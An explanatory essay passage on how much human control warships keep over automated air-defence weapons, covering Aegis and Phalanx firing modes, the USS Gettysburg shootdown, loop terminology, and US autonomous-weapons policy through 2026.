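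Other operators turn the order into a launch. Young (1992), in *Comparison of Combat System Architectures for Future Surface Combatants*, counts the crew as part of the combat system and lists posts such as missile system supervisor, radar system controller and combat system coordinator. Orders can take time to reach them. Naval Safety Command's *Shipboard Missile Firing Mishap* describes a ship in the Mediterranean on which, just after 2330, a supervisor woke two petty officers for missile duty after a call from the tactical action officer. One of them at first thought it was an exercise. At about 2338 the tactical action officer was on the phone again, urging the men to hurry. A crew already at its battle stations avoids this delay, so a few minutes' warning can help a ship more than a faster computer.

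The admiral in charge of a carrier group usually delegates air defence to one subordinate, often the captain of a cruiser, and other parts of the fight to other subordinates. They act on their own initiative and report their actions, and the admiral steps in only to forbid something. The US Navy calls this command by negation. It is part of the Navy's Composite Warfare Commander concept, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff cite as an example of decentralised command. A captain can run a ship in the same way, for instance by telling the tactical action officer to engage any missile from a certain sector unless the captain objects.

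Under command by negation, a superior's silence counts as consent, so the superior has to hear of a plan early enough to object to it. Navy training has not always stressed this. A surface warfare training slide in *Fighting Doctrine*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) archive of military documents, quotes the Navy's guidance to ships to "take the tactical initiative, and inform superiors of the results". Superiors who learn only the results can no longer stop the action. The slide's notes describe the guidance as a slight change of emphasis from the older instruction to keep superiors informed along the way.

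Supervised automatic fire has the same structure, with the combat system in the subordinate's place. But a subordinate officer who has doubts can hold back or ask the flagship, while a combat system fires once a track meets the conditions, unless its designers or the crew have set it to wait. U.S. Navy doctrine defines command as making decisions and ordering action, and control as monitoring and influencing that action. By those definitions, whoever switches on an automatic weapon is exercising command, and an officer who watches it is exercising control.

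### Design and testing

Engineers ashore make the earliest choices that affect a shot. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in weapon systems* (Directive 3000.09) requires designers to give operators clear feedback on a system's status and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. It also requires rigorous checks of the hardware and software, realistic testing, and a design that lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

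Engineers have plenty of time for this, since an integrated combat system takes ten to twelve years to go from concept to deployment, according to Young. They know how the radar and the computers behave, but not which sea the ship will be in or who will be flying over it. They can change more than anyone later in the sequence: which firing modes exist, how long the system waits before an automatic launch, and whether a screen warns operators that a piece of equipment has failed. In one case Young describes, the Navy wants to add a new missile to an Aegis ship. To show it properly on the displays that the captain and tactical action officer use, programmers have to make major changes to the interfaces between several subsystems, which sailors can't do at sea.

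Testing has improved a good deal since the 1940s. Just after the Second World War, according to Young, crews coordinated sensors and weapons by hand, and the Navy did not test the pieces as a complete system until they were aboard the ship. Radar-directed missiles made manual coordination impossible, because only computers could do the calculations in time. For Aegis, the Navy assembled almost the whole system at a site on land, simulated the missiles and launchers there, and later fired live missiles from a development model at sea. *The shield of the fleet* (Watermolen, 2025) describes a similar progression today, from desktop simulations to land sites, then linked facilities, then trials at sea.

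Some faults remain after these checks. Nicholas Fronzo, who directs the Aegis programme at the Navy's Dahlgren laboratory, told Watermolen that engineers inform the fleet of known defects so that operators can work around them. This makes sense, but it leaves part of the design check to the watch, who may not know about a defect when they need to. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American fighter. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the operators on duty did not know their identification equipment was failing. A Navy officer told reporters that a related software problem affected ships across the fleet. Another said the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the incident on fixing faults in Aegis.

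Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) calls for certification before the government awards a contract, so that officials and Congress can examine a weapon's design choices and learn where it is likely to fail. Certification would help with weaknesses that engineers can find in advance, but less with equipment breakdowns during a deployment, which operators can learn about only from their screens or each other.

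### Rules of engagement and the captain's orders

National leaders and military headquarters write the rules of engagement over days or weeks. They know the political situation, the enemy's weapons and the general pattern of civil traffic. They can widen or narrow the circumstances in which a crew may fire, but they can't tell the crew which track is hostile. Directive 3000.09 requires everyone who authorises, directs or operates an autonomous weapon to follow these rules, the law of war and the weapon's safety rules.

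Air-defence commanders in the American and allied forces set a weapons control status, which matters especially for contacts that nobody has identified. Under "weapons free", crews may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at contacts they have identified as hostile. A commander who changes the status therefore changes whether crews may fire at a contact while an operator is still hesitating to identify it. A ship may defend itself under either status.

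The captain then adds battle orders, the ship's own instructions on matters such as when to wake the captain and who may fire at what. According to the training slide from FAS, students should not confuse these with fighting doctrine, the manuals on how to fight the ship. By this stage the people writing the orders know the mission, the crew and the week's intelligence. They have perhaps a day to think, and they do not yet have a particular target.

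### Doctrine statements and the Aegis firing modes

The crew uses doctrine statements to turn some of these intentions into computer settings. The Department of Defense's *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a specification for ship combat system manuals, describes how crews enter doctrine by hand to "adjust and select automated system reactions". It also requires the manuals to contain information that helps a crew write doctrine for its own ship, including what the system can and cannot do in manual, semi-automatic and automatic operation.

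A simple statement might label an unknown track hostile if it is below 3,000 m, flies faster than 200 m/s, is closing on the ship and comes within 40 km. Officers who know the combat system draft the statements and the captain approves them, usually hours or days ahead, though the crew can switch a prepared statement on or off much faster. The crew can also change every number in it. The minimum speed of 200 m/s would leave out nearly all airliners, which seldom fly that fast so low, but include a fighter hurrying back to its carrier. If the crew raises the minimum to 350 m/s to protect the fighter, the statement will no longer cover a subsonic cruise missile.

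The response may be a label, as here, or an engagement. The Department of Defense's specification distinguishes manual, semi-automatic and automatic pairing, where pairing means assigning a threat to a particular weapon. Broadly, an operator picks the weapon in manual mode, accepts or changes the computer's proposal in semi-automatic mode, and leaves the choice to the computer in automatic mode. Parts of the specification treat manual operation as the basic case and the other two as alternates.

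A crew can let the computer match every incoming missile with an interceptor and still require a person to order each launch, so an "automatic" mode can refer to pairing a weapon with a target or to firing it. In Watermolen's account of an Aegis engagement, operators select the weapon while the computer calculates the timing and the intercept point, so a person is still in the loop however fast the calculation.

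Aegis can also fire without a separate command for each shot. In the U.S. Army's *Critical thinking with Paul Scharre*, Scharre, an American writer on autonomous weapons, refers to a "full auto-special" setting. He points out that people aboard an Aegis ship supervise the system and can turn it off. He is answering those who say newer fully automatic weapons are nothing special because the Navy has used such weapons for decades. For the comparison to hold, he says, the crew would have to set the ship to full automatic, point it at enemy territory and get off.

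Scharre is right that having a crew who can switch the system off greatly reduces the risk, because they can limit how long a mistake continues. They may still be too late to save the first target, depending on whether the system gives any warning before it fires and whether somebody is watching the right track.

The captain chooses the mode, or lets the tactical action officer choose it within limits. The conditions can include direction, height and speed, so the crew might allow automatic fire at low, fast contacts from seaward and require approval for everything else. When they set these conditions, they know the intelligence warnings, the flight schedule and roughly how many missiles to expect.

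Johnson, Miller and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Machine Weapons Engagement Decisions*, recommend varying the degree of automation with the situation. Operators should weigh the options when there is time, but the system may have to make engagement decisions more automatically when time is very short. Someone has to notice that time has become short, and a crew that waits for a mass of missiles to appear loses part of its decision window to changing modes. If the crew instead changes early, on a warning, it may run the automatic setting for a whole day because of an attack that lasts five minutes. For the rest of that day, the setting applies to friendly aircraft, neutral aircraft and clutter.

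### Identification

Identification is the first check on the contact itself. The operators work from whatever clues they have so far, such as a coded reply or where the contact first appeared. They can change the label, ask for another sensor, or ask a friendly aircraft to look. They may have twenty minutes for an aircraft at medium height, but for a sea-skimming missile they have to fit identification into the same short window as every other step in the decision.

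All this evidence reaches the officers through the track picture. Bath (2020), in *Overview of Platforms and Combat Systems*, explains that a combat system must merge data from many sensors and resolve conflicts between them to give decision-makers a single usable picture. A shared picture reduces disagreement, but it also makes the later checks less independent than they look on an organisation chart. If the identification operator, the air-warfare coordinator, the tactical action officer and the captain each had an independent 70 per cent chance of noticing a wrong label, all four would miss it less than 1 per cent of the time. But if the error is in the picture they all use, they may do little better than one person, who would miss it 30 per cent of the time.

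Something like this seems to have happened on the Gettysburg. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the returning fighters were labeled "unknown" instead of "friendly", and that investigators found a false belief that the data link and the identification equipment were working. The captain had lost awareness of the situation and, according to the investigation, his team could not help him regain it. A useful second opinion has to come from a source outside the shared picture, such as the carrier's air controllers, another ship's radar or a lookout on deck.

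### Approving or stopping the shot

When a person must approve each shot, the tactical action officer or the captain decides and an operator gives the firing command. Whoever decides knows everything the watch has learned about the track and has the decision window to fire, wait, jam the contact first or choose another weapon. When the system fires unless somebody stops it, that person knows the same things but has only the veto window. Americans for Responsible Innovation puts this window at "low single-digit seconds" even for fast systems such as Aegis, but gives no measurement to support the estimate.

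If the officer is distracted, a ship that needs approval to fire won't fire and may be hit by a missile, while a ship that fires unless the officer vetoes the shot may hit a friendly target. Which failure is worse depends on the mix of tracks. With ten missiles inbound and no aircraft in the sky, a crew should worry more about failing to fire. The veto arrangement is more dangerous on a quiet night when fighters are returning to the carrier.

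### The Phalanx gun

On the Phalanx close-in gun, this choice is a switch setting. In automatic mode, once the gun's radars and computer have picked out a threat, the computer opens fire by itself and determines when the target has been destroyed. In manual mode, the computer only recommends firing, and an operator fires the gun. The operator works from a panel in the combat information center or another near the mount, and can override the gun to break off an engagement. General Dynamics' sales brochure *Phalanx Close-In Weapon System* (2024) describes every step from searching to assessing the kill as "completely autonomous".

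Phalanx does all this "without assistance from other shipboard systems", according to a description on the FAS website. This is useful on a damaged ship because the gun can keep working after the combat system fails. It also means that a correct "friendly" label in Aegis may not protect an aircraft from the gun. If a helicopter is about to land, someone has to hold the gun's fire as well as label the track.

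An operator has very little time to intervene during an engagement. A missile at 300 m/s covers its last mile in a little over five seconds, and one at 900 m/s in less than two. General Dynamics gives the gun's rate of fire as 3,000 or 4,500 rounds a minute, and the magazine holds 1,550. At the higher rate, 75 rounds a second, the gun empties the magazine in about 21 seconds. If an operator takes two seconds to react to a mistaken burst, the gun has already fired 150 rounds. So whoever chose automatic mode, perhaps at the start of the watch, exercised most of the human control over a burst at a fast target.

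The operator has a much better chance against slower targets. RTX's *Last line of defense* explains that the Block 1B version of the gun has an infrared camera and control stations where operators can see and identify a target before engaging it. A motorboat at 40 knots needs about 78 seconds to cover the last mile, which is long enough for someone to look at the picture and recognise a fishing boat. The camera helps very little against a missile that arrives in five seconds.

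### Stopping an interceptor in flight

After launch, the crew can try to stop the interceptor before it reaches its target, and they can stop the next one from launching. They may learn something new in that time, often because the people under fire call on the radio.

In American air-defence usage, "cease fire" ends further launches but lets missiles already in flight continue. "Hold fire" is an emergency order that also requires the crew to stop those missiles from intercepting, if that is technically possible. An officer who uses the more familiar "cease fire" to abort an engagement could prevent further launches but still lose the aircraft that a missile is already approaching.

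Whether the crew can comply depends on the weapon. Constantine (2001), writing about the Johns Hopkins University laboratory that helped develop Aegis, mentions a two-way radio data link between ship and missile. Such a link could in principle carry a self-destruct command, but that doesn't prove every interceptor accepts one. In the last seconds of flight, some interceptors home on the ship's radar beam as it reflects off the target, and the crew may be able to make them miss by switching off the beam.

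The Gettysburg also fired at a second fighter, but that missile missed. The Washington Times (2025) reported that it "deactivated before impact". According to Marine Corps Times, the aircrew saw its motor burn out, felt it pass a plane length or two behind them and watched it explode in the water. Neither report identifies anyone who ordered the missile to stop, so the incident is poor evidence that crews can call one back. The battle watch captain, the officer running the watch, did not negate the engagement or order anyone to break it off, hold fire or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report. An interceptor in such an engagement flies for well under a minute. An order after the first shot could still have protected the second aircraft, which came under fire about a minute later.

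### A comparison with the Royal Navy

In the operations room, the Royal Navy's counterpart to the combat information center, a principal warfare officer fights the ship on authority that the captain delegates, much as an American tactical action officer does. British ships also carry Phalanx, including the Block 1B version, according to Fandom's *Phalanx CIWS*, a volunteer-edited encyclopedia page. Both navies therefore have to choose whether Phalanx fires on its own or only recommends firing.

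Neither navy publishes its detailed firing procedures, so their individual orders can't be compared. But *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, by two British specialists, Frizell and Weir (2024), proposes a way to divide tasks between crew and machine on future warships. It adapts the six-level scale that engineers use for self-driving cars. At level 2 the operator is in control, although the machine does much of the task. At level 3 the machine is in control and the operator monitors it. At level 4 the machine can run by itself in selected conditions, and at level 5 in all conditions.

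Frizell and Weir recommend avoiding levels 3 and 4 if possible. The machine is likely to need help in the most complex situations, and the operator would have to take over at short notice without having followed events. They also warn that a navy can create a level 3 arrangement without noticing, by automating two operators' jobs and leaving one person to watch both.

On this scale, approval of each shot belongs roughly at level 2, supervised automatic fire at level 3, and automatic fire within preset limits at level 4. Followed strictly, the advice would require both navies to give up the automatic mode on Phalanx, which seems too strong. Frizell and Weir are writing about highly autonomous ships in general, and a missile five seconds away may leave too little time for level 2. They accept human monitoring for short tasks in which the person stays engaged, such as parking a car. A Phalanx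 engagement is even shorter, but a supervisor may wait weeks for those few seconds of firing. Their advice applies better to longer-range interceptors, because officers often have a minute or more to approve those shots.

### One contact under three settings

Suppose a friendly jet with a broken transponder is returning towards the destroyer at 220 m/s and a height of 3,000 m. The ship's radar, mounted 20 m above the sea, can first detect it at about 244 km, and the operators label it "unknown". The crew has entered a doctrine statement that covers unknown tracks flying faster than 200 m/s and closing to within 40 km, and the rules of engagement permit fire at such contacts. The jet comes within 40 km about 15 minutes after it crosses the radar horizon.

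The officers want to hit a real attacker at least 20 km away, since an aircraft can release its own weapons. Interceptors average 800 m/s, as before. By the decision-window formula, the officers must fire before the jet comes within 25.5 km, which happens 66 seconds after it crosses the 40 km line.

If officers must approve each shot, the system recommends an engagement at 40 km, then waits. They can spend up to 66 seconds calling the jet again, asking the carrier about overdue aircraft or checking with another ship. If they do nothing, the system does not fire.

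Suppose the supervised automatic setting gives a ten-second warning before launch. A supervisor who sees the warning and has doubts can stop the shot. Stopping it adds little risk to the ship, because the officers still have at least 56 seconds to fire if the contact turns out to be hostile. But the supervisor has to see the warning, which may be one of several on a busy night.

In the third setting, automatic fire within preset limits, the interceptor launches as soon as the jet crosses the line. During the roughly 39 seconds before it arrives, the crew can only try to abort. If the interceptor can't be aborted in flight, the human is out of the loop for this engagement, though the crew can still switch the mode off before the next one.

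| Where someone could catch the wrong label | Each shot approved | Supervised automatic | Automatic within preset limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the doctrine statement | Hours, no particular target in view | The same | The same |
| Identification before the 40 km line | About 15 minutes | About 15 minutes | About 15 minutes |
| Approval or veto before launch | Up to 66 seconds | 10 seconds | None |
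| Abort after launch, if the interceptor allows it | 25 to 39 seconds | About 37 seconds | About 39 seconds |

The operators have the same quarter of an hour to identify the jet in every setting, but the effect of their label depends on the setting. When officers approve each shot, "unknown" is advice to the tactical action officer. Under the automatic setting, it is one of the conditions for launch, so an identification operator becomes the last person able to prevent a shot, despite having no authority to order one. A captain who selects that setting should make sure the operators know which doctrine statements are active and which tracks are close to meeting them. Otherwise an operator may leave a doubtful label for later, as would be reasonable in manual operation, and the ship may fire before the operator returns to it.

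The times in the table are much shorter for a missile that crosses the horizon at 900 m/s. The crew has about 16 seconds for both identification and approval, so it loses much less opportunity for correction by choosing the automatic setting than it would against a slower missile.

In all three settings a person has judged that force is justified. The tactical action officer who approves a shot makes that judgement about this jet, with 15 minutes of evidence about it. But the captain who switched on automatic fire made it hours before the jet took off, for every contact that might meet the conditions.

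The captain's earlier judgement leaves out evidence that arrives later. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the captain expects 95 of every 100 contacts that meet the conditions to be attackers and five to be friendly. While the jet is inbound, the carrier reports that one of its aircraft is overdue from that direction. If such a report is 20 times as likely when the contact is friendly as when it is hostile, the odds that the contact is friendly rise from 5:95 to 100:95, slightly better than even. An officer who heard the report would hold fire. The doctrine statement contains no condition about overdue aircraft, so unless someone changes the label or switches the statement off, the system fires based on the captain's original estimate.

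Judging early has advantages. The captain can consult intelligence staff and a lawyer, test the statement against recordings of past traffic, and think without alarms sounding. A tired officer at three in the morning can do none of this, and may be worse at judging the particular target despite having more information about it. How much a ship loses by firing automatically therefore depends on how much the crew could learn between writing the statement and the last useful moment to fire, and on whether they would use it well. They could learn very little about a fast sea-skimmer but a great deal about an aircraft at 3,000 m, so a captain has good reason to keep such aircraft out of any statement that leads directly to a launch. Where the captain does allow automatic fire, the crew can keep the judgement closer to the targets it will apply to by limiting the statement to one sector and switching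 it off after an hour unless the captain renews it.

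## What counts as human control of a weapon

A captain who limits automatic fire to one sector for one hour clearly has some control over the ship's weapons, but by the most common definition, no human controls the individual shots. Officials, campaigners and diplomats have argued over such cases for more than a decade, and the rules on autonomous weapons depend on the outcome.

### In, on and out of the loop

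With a human in the loop, the system fires only if a person approves that engagement. With a human on the loop, it fires unless a supervisor stops it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can approve or stop an individual engagement once the system is active. One ship can use all three arrangements at the same time if its officers approve each long-range interceptor launch, supervise automatic fire in one sector and leave a close-in gun to engage anything that gets through.

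These labels describe what happens if the person does nothing and whether the person can change that outcome. They don't account for what the person knows, so they give odd results in hard cases.

An officer who must approve every shot is in the loop, even if, after months of sound recommendations, the officer presses the button without reading the screen. We can measure what the approval adds by comparing how often an officer approves sound recommendations with how often the same officer approves mistaken ones. An officer who approves 98 per cent of the sound ones and 60 per cent of the mistaken ones prevents two wrong shots in five, but also blocks 2 per cent of the sound ones. An officer who approves everything prevents no wrong shots. Requiring approval still keeps the ship from firing when nobody is at the console, but most people who ask for a human in the loop want more than that.

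A supervisor with a two-second veto counts as "on the loop" whether or not they had time to decide before the warning appeared. If the carrier has just reported an overdue jet and the supervisor has already decided to stop any engagement on that bearing, two seconds is enough to carry out a decision that took several minutes. If the warning is the first the supervisor has heard of the track, they must notice the warning, read it, judge it and move a hand in the same two seconds.

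A captain might permit automatic fire only at tracks below 30 m and faster than 250 m/s, in a 40-degree sector facing the open sea, for twenty minutes, after the air controller has confirmed that no friendly aircraft are there. If nobody can stop the individual shot, the human is out of the loop, yet very little except an anti-ship missile could meet those conditions. Suppose one in 200 contacts that meet them is harmless. The looser doctrine statement in the earlier example, with its invented figure of five friendly contacts in every 100, would produce ten times as many wrong shots per engagement if an officer approved every shot without reading the details.

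| Case | Label | If the person does nothing | What the person knows about this target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer approves every prompt unread | In the loop | The ship holds fire | Nothing |
| Supervisor has a two-second veto | On the loop | The ship fires | Whatever the supervisor worked out before the warning |
| Captain sets tight limits, then lets the system fire | Out of the loop | The ship fires | Only that it will have met the conditions |

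The example shows that moving a human from "out of" the loop to "in" it does not necessarily make a wrong shot less likely. But a lower error rate is not the same as control. The captain's system might have a good record only because the sea was empty, and if something unexpected enters the sector, nobody can respond in time.

### Automation at each step of the loop

The labels also treat automation as a single quantity, although a ship can automate one part of an engagement and leave another to its crew. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, specialists in how people work with machines, proposed dividing a task into four functions, each of which designers can automate to a different degree. The functions roughly match Boyd's phases.

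| Function | Boyd's phase | Little automation on a warship | Much automation on a warship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Observe | Operators point sensors and pick out echoes | The radar searches and opens tracks by itself |
| Analysing information | Orient | Operators label tracks and judge threats | Doctrine statements apply labels and software ranks the threats |
| Selecting a decision | Decide | Officers work out the options | The computer chooses a weapon and a target |
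| Carrying out the action | Act | Operators launch and aim | The system launches and guides the interceptor |

"A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation" (2000) uses a ten-point scale for how much a computer does in selecting a decision. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it offers a full set of options, at level 3 a short list, and at level 4 a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if a person approves, and at level 6 it gives a person a limited time to veto the action before it acts. From level 7 upwards it acts without asking, and the levels differ in whether it tells anyone. "In the loop" corresponds to levels 1 to 5, "on the loop" to level 6, and "out of the loop" to levels 7 to 10.

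The scheme is most useful for comparing ships that share a label, such as "in the loop." On one destroyer, operators identify each track and an officer chooses among several weapons. On another, doctrine statements identify the tracks, software ranks the threats, and the officer sees one track marked hostile beside one proposed weapon. Both officers are in the loop because both give the final approval. But the second officer is judging the software's conclusion, and may have to work back through its analysis to find out whether it is wrong. A navy can therefore shift a good deal of control from people to software while still requiring an officer to approve each firing.

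Parasuraman and his colleagues intended the scheme for designers. They recommended judging each proposed level of automation first by its effect on the operator's workload, awareness and skill, and then by the system's reliability and the consequences of its mistakes. They were therefore more willing to accept heavy automation in gathering and analysing information than in choosing risky actions. They made an exception for emergencies that leave a person no time to respond. An attack by a sea-skimming missile travelling at 900 m/s is a fair example.

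However, the scheme does not account for the captain's twenty-minute rule. It rates how the work is divided during an engagement, so a tightly limited automatic mode and an unlimited one get the same high score. A scale for control would also need to record when a person made the relevant judgement and how many engagements it covered.

### Rival standards

Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" to the debate in 2013. The phrase was meant to exclude cases where an officer approves everything without reading it, and most later definitions exclude them too. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested in 2015 that meaningful human control has three parts: people make informed and conscious decisions about using the weapon, they know enough about the target, the weapon and the setting to judge whether the use is lawful, and designers and trainers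 have made the weapon controllable in practice. None of this requires a person to approve each shot. The captain with the narrow sector could meet all three conditions if the information about the sector is good.

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a stricter account. A system is under meaningful human control only if its behaviour responds to the reasons that matter to the people responsible for it, and if someone involved in its design or use understands what it can do and accepts responsibility for its effects. A doctrine statement with no condition about overdue aircraft fails the first requirement when an aircraft is reported overdue, because the report would stop any officer from firing but has no effect on the system. It might meet the requirement on a day without such a report. The same rule can therefore be under human control one day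 but not the next, which is awkward legally but seems accurate.

The United States prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its delegation to the Geneva talks explained in 2018 that no single level suits every weapon and setting, and that judgement over the use of force does not require manual control of the weapon. On this view, what matters is that people decide how, when, where and why to use it. The phrase fits ship defence well, since the level of judgement appropriate for an aircraft flying at 3,000 m would be impossible for a missile flying at 5 m. But it gives no example of a level that would be too low. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) observes that the phrase "has lacked a clear definition".

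The two phrases are closer than they may seem. Supporters of either could accept a Phalanx gun in automatic mode but reject a system that gives its operator two seconds to veto an attack on an unfamiliar track. They disagree more about who should decide whether human control is sufficient. "Appropriate" leaves that decision to the armed force using the weapon, while campaigners want "meaningful" to be a test that outsiders can apply and a state can fail.

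The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which acts as guardian of the laws of war, has put more weight on practical limits. In 2021 it recommended that states restrict the kinds of target an autonomous weapon may engage, the area and length of time in which it may operate, and the situations in which forces use it, and that they require effective supervision. A captain can write most of these measures into a doctrine statement, which raises the question of whether limits set beforehand are a form of control or a substitute for it.

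### Whether limits set in advance count as control

The best argument for counting advance approval as human control starts from the fact that every weapon takes effect after the decision to use it. An officer who approves an interceptor is predicting that the target will still be hostile when the interceptor arrives half a minute later. An officer who approves fire at "all four missiles from that launch site" has judged a group. If a fifth missile appears and the system engages it under the same order, the officer has approved a description of targets. A captain who approves a description for the next twenty minutes is making the same kind of decision for a longer period. If approval of the group counts as control, it is hard to say why the captain's order should not.

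There is also a practical reason to count the captain's advance limits as human control. With four fast missiles incoming, an officer has about four seconds for each. If a rule required separate approvals, the ship would lose the chance to fire some of its shots or, more likely, the approvals would become a formality. The record would then show that a junior officer made the decision, although the captain had decided nearly everything when choosing the settings. Counting the limits as control puts the responsibility on the captain, who had time to think.

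However, a captain who sets limits on a weapon approves a type of target without seeing the particular one. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977), to which the United States is not a party, requires attackers to call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. That duty assumes that someone is able to notice. If nobody is observing, even a weapon with excellent limits meets the requirement only technically, because nobody will find out about a mistake in time to stop the attack.

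Limits are also elastic. If forty degrees and twenty minutes count as control, an advocate can ask about ninety degrees and a day, then about the whole Gulf for a whole deployment, and at no point does control obviously stop. This seems the more serious objection, but it can be answered with some arithmetic. Suppose harmless contacts that happen to meet the conditions turn up at random at an average rate of λ per hour. The chance that at least one turns up while the rule is active for T hours is

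1 − e^(−λT)

Suppose that something harmless meets the rule's firing criteria in the 40-degree sector once every hundred hours on average. If the rule is active for twenty minutes, the risk that the system will fire on something harmless is about 1 in 300. If the captain leaves it on for a day, the risk rises to 21 per cent. If the captain also widens it to the full circle, and traffic is equally heavy in every direction, the risk reaches 88 per cent. The form of control is the same in all three cases, but in the last the captain has in effect accepted that the system will fire on something harmless.

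So advance limits can count as control to the extent that the captain can foresee which contacts will meet them. The captain can do this for a short period over a recently checked area of sea. It becomes harder as the area and the hours grow, and it is impossible if the captain does not know λ or if an air-traffic centre reroutes the airliners at noon. Even at their best, the limits give the captain control over a set of engagements but leave nobody in control of an unexpected one. As the example of the returning jet showed, that gap matters much more for a slow aircraft than for a fast sea-skimming missile.

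### Replacing the loop

Several writers would drop the loop vocabulary. In a 2016 article, Scharre divided the human role into three jobs: the essential operator, without whom the weapon works badly; the moral agent, who judges whether force is justified; and the fail-safe, who stops the weapon when it goes wrong. The officer who approves everything without reading it is meant to do all three jobs and does none of them properly. The captain who sets tight limits acts as a moral agent beforehand, but the ship still needs someone else as a fail-safe. These terms are more useful than "in the loop" and "on the loop" for deciding whom to put at which console.

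Merel Ekelhof, a Dutch legal scholar, argued in 2019 that the debate focuses too much on the last person to act before a weapon fires. Armed forces spread control across a long process in which different people set objectives, check targets, choose weapons and assess the results. Her account fits the human checks aboard a ship, which begin years before a missile appears. But when control is spread this way, each participant can assume that somebody else exercised it.

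*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, proposes amending the official definition of a weapon system to include the entire kill chain. On a warship, this would put software that labels and ranks tracks under the same rules as the launcher, which makes sense given how much can depend on a track's label. It could also bring in nearly every computer in the combat information center, and reviewers with that much to cover may not examine any of it closely. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, prefers to update the existing definitions.

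For naval purposes, it would be enough to replace the label "human on the loop" with a short description. It would state who judged that force was justified, how long before the shot they did so, how many possible targets the judgment covered, what information they had, and how long anyone had to stop the shot. This is clumsier than the label, but it would distinguish a supervisor who expects the jet from one who doesn't.

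### Directive 3000.09 and the defence of crewed ships

The definitions have legal consequences in the United States mainly through Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The Federation of American Scientists reported at the time that the directive defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets without further operator input. The Pentagon issued the current text in January 2023 to reflect changes in technology, the department's structure and the security environment, but left the core of the policy unchanged, according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023).

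The Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons does not require a human in the loop. It permits weapons that can select and engage targets without further human input, and it classes them as autonomous even if a person supervises them and can override them. Most of these weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. They must also complete their engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If they cannot, they must break off or request an operator's input. American policy therefore already treats limits set in advance as one part of human judgement.

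Ship defence has an exemption from the senior approvals, but the directive's other requirements still apply. The exemption covers supervised systems that defend a crewed platform or base at close quarters against time-critical attacks or saturation attacks (those with more incoming weapons than the defenders can handle one at a time), provided the systems select objects and not people as targets.

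A Phalanx gun firing at a missile in its last mile fits this description almost exactly. An interceptor launched automatically at an aircraft 40 km away fits less well, because that is hardly close defence and the crew may have a minute to think. The fit is worse still if the aircraft is heading for another ship. The condition about objects also protects people less than it seems to. An airliner is an object, so if a combat system has classed it as an attacker, it is a permitted kind of target even with passengers aboard.

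The directive's standard for supervision is also looser than "on the loop" suggests. It requires that operators be able to step in and end engagements before the damage becomes unacceptable. A supervisor who could stop the second burst but not the first may well meet that standard, depending on what the first burst hit.

### The targeting doctrine and the June memorandum

Two documents from 2026 bear on the future of this policy. The earlier one, a new edition of the Pentagon's joint targeting doctrine, concerns attacks on chosen targets, not defence against missiles. The Pentagon approved it in April but did not publish it. Bloomberg reviewed a copy, and its report, carried by NDTV, describes a new chapter on the future of targeting. The chapter contrasts current systems, in which a human initiates actions, with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the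 speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

This is a forecast in a doctrine manual, and it doesn't authorize anyone to remove an operator. The manual also warns against over-reliance on AI output, calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't provide them, and holds commanders responsible whatever tool they use. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The Navy has had guns that open fire by themselves since 1980, so the statement can be true only if such guns don't count as AI, or if the critical decision is the one to switch them on. Both readings are defensible, and there is good reason to distrust the phrase "in the loop" because an official can use it for either.

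On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which required the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year after that. The new version must ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The memorandum also calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and correct it as needed. This definition does not require human approval before the system acts. A supervisor who can stop the second shot meets it, as does a captain who reads the log and changes the doctrine statement for the next day.

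Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, objected to the pace. In a letter first reported in DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he asked how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons from hitting American troops. Gallego (2026) also worried that an adversary could manipulate hastily fielded systems to cause such an incident and get host countries to withdraw access to bases or airspace.

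The definition of autonomy also matters to suppliers. Anthropic, an American AI company, wanted contractual assurances that the military would not put its models in fully autonomous weapons, while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted on any use the Pentagon deemed lawful, according to AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The company sued after the administration moved to stop federal agencies from using its products. The effect of such an assurance depends on how "fully autonomous weapons" is defined, and the 2023 directive already classifies a supervised gun as autonomous.

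The 90 days ran out on 3 September 2026. No updated directive appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest public version. The Pentagon may have met its deadline without publishing the update, since it had kept the targeting doctrine unpublished in the spring.

### What Congress has and has not enacted

Congress has so far legislated more on reporting than on control. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09, so members could learn of a new version before the public does. Another provision, which the Emerging Technology Observatory summarises, calls for similar notice of any waiver, including the reason, the weapon and the expected duration.

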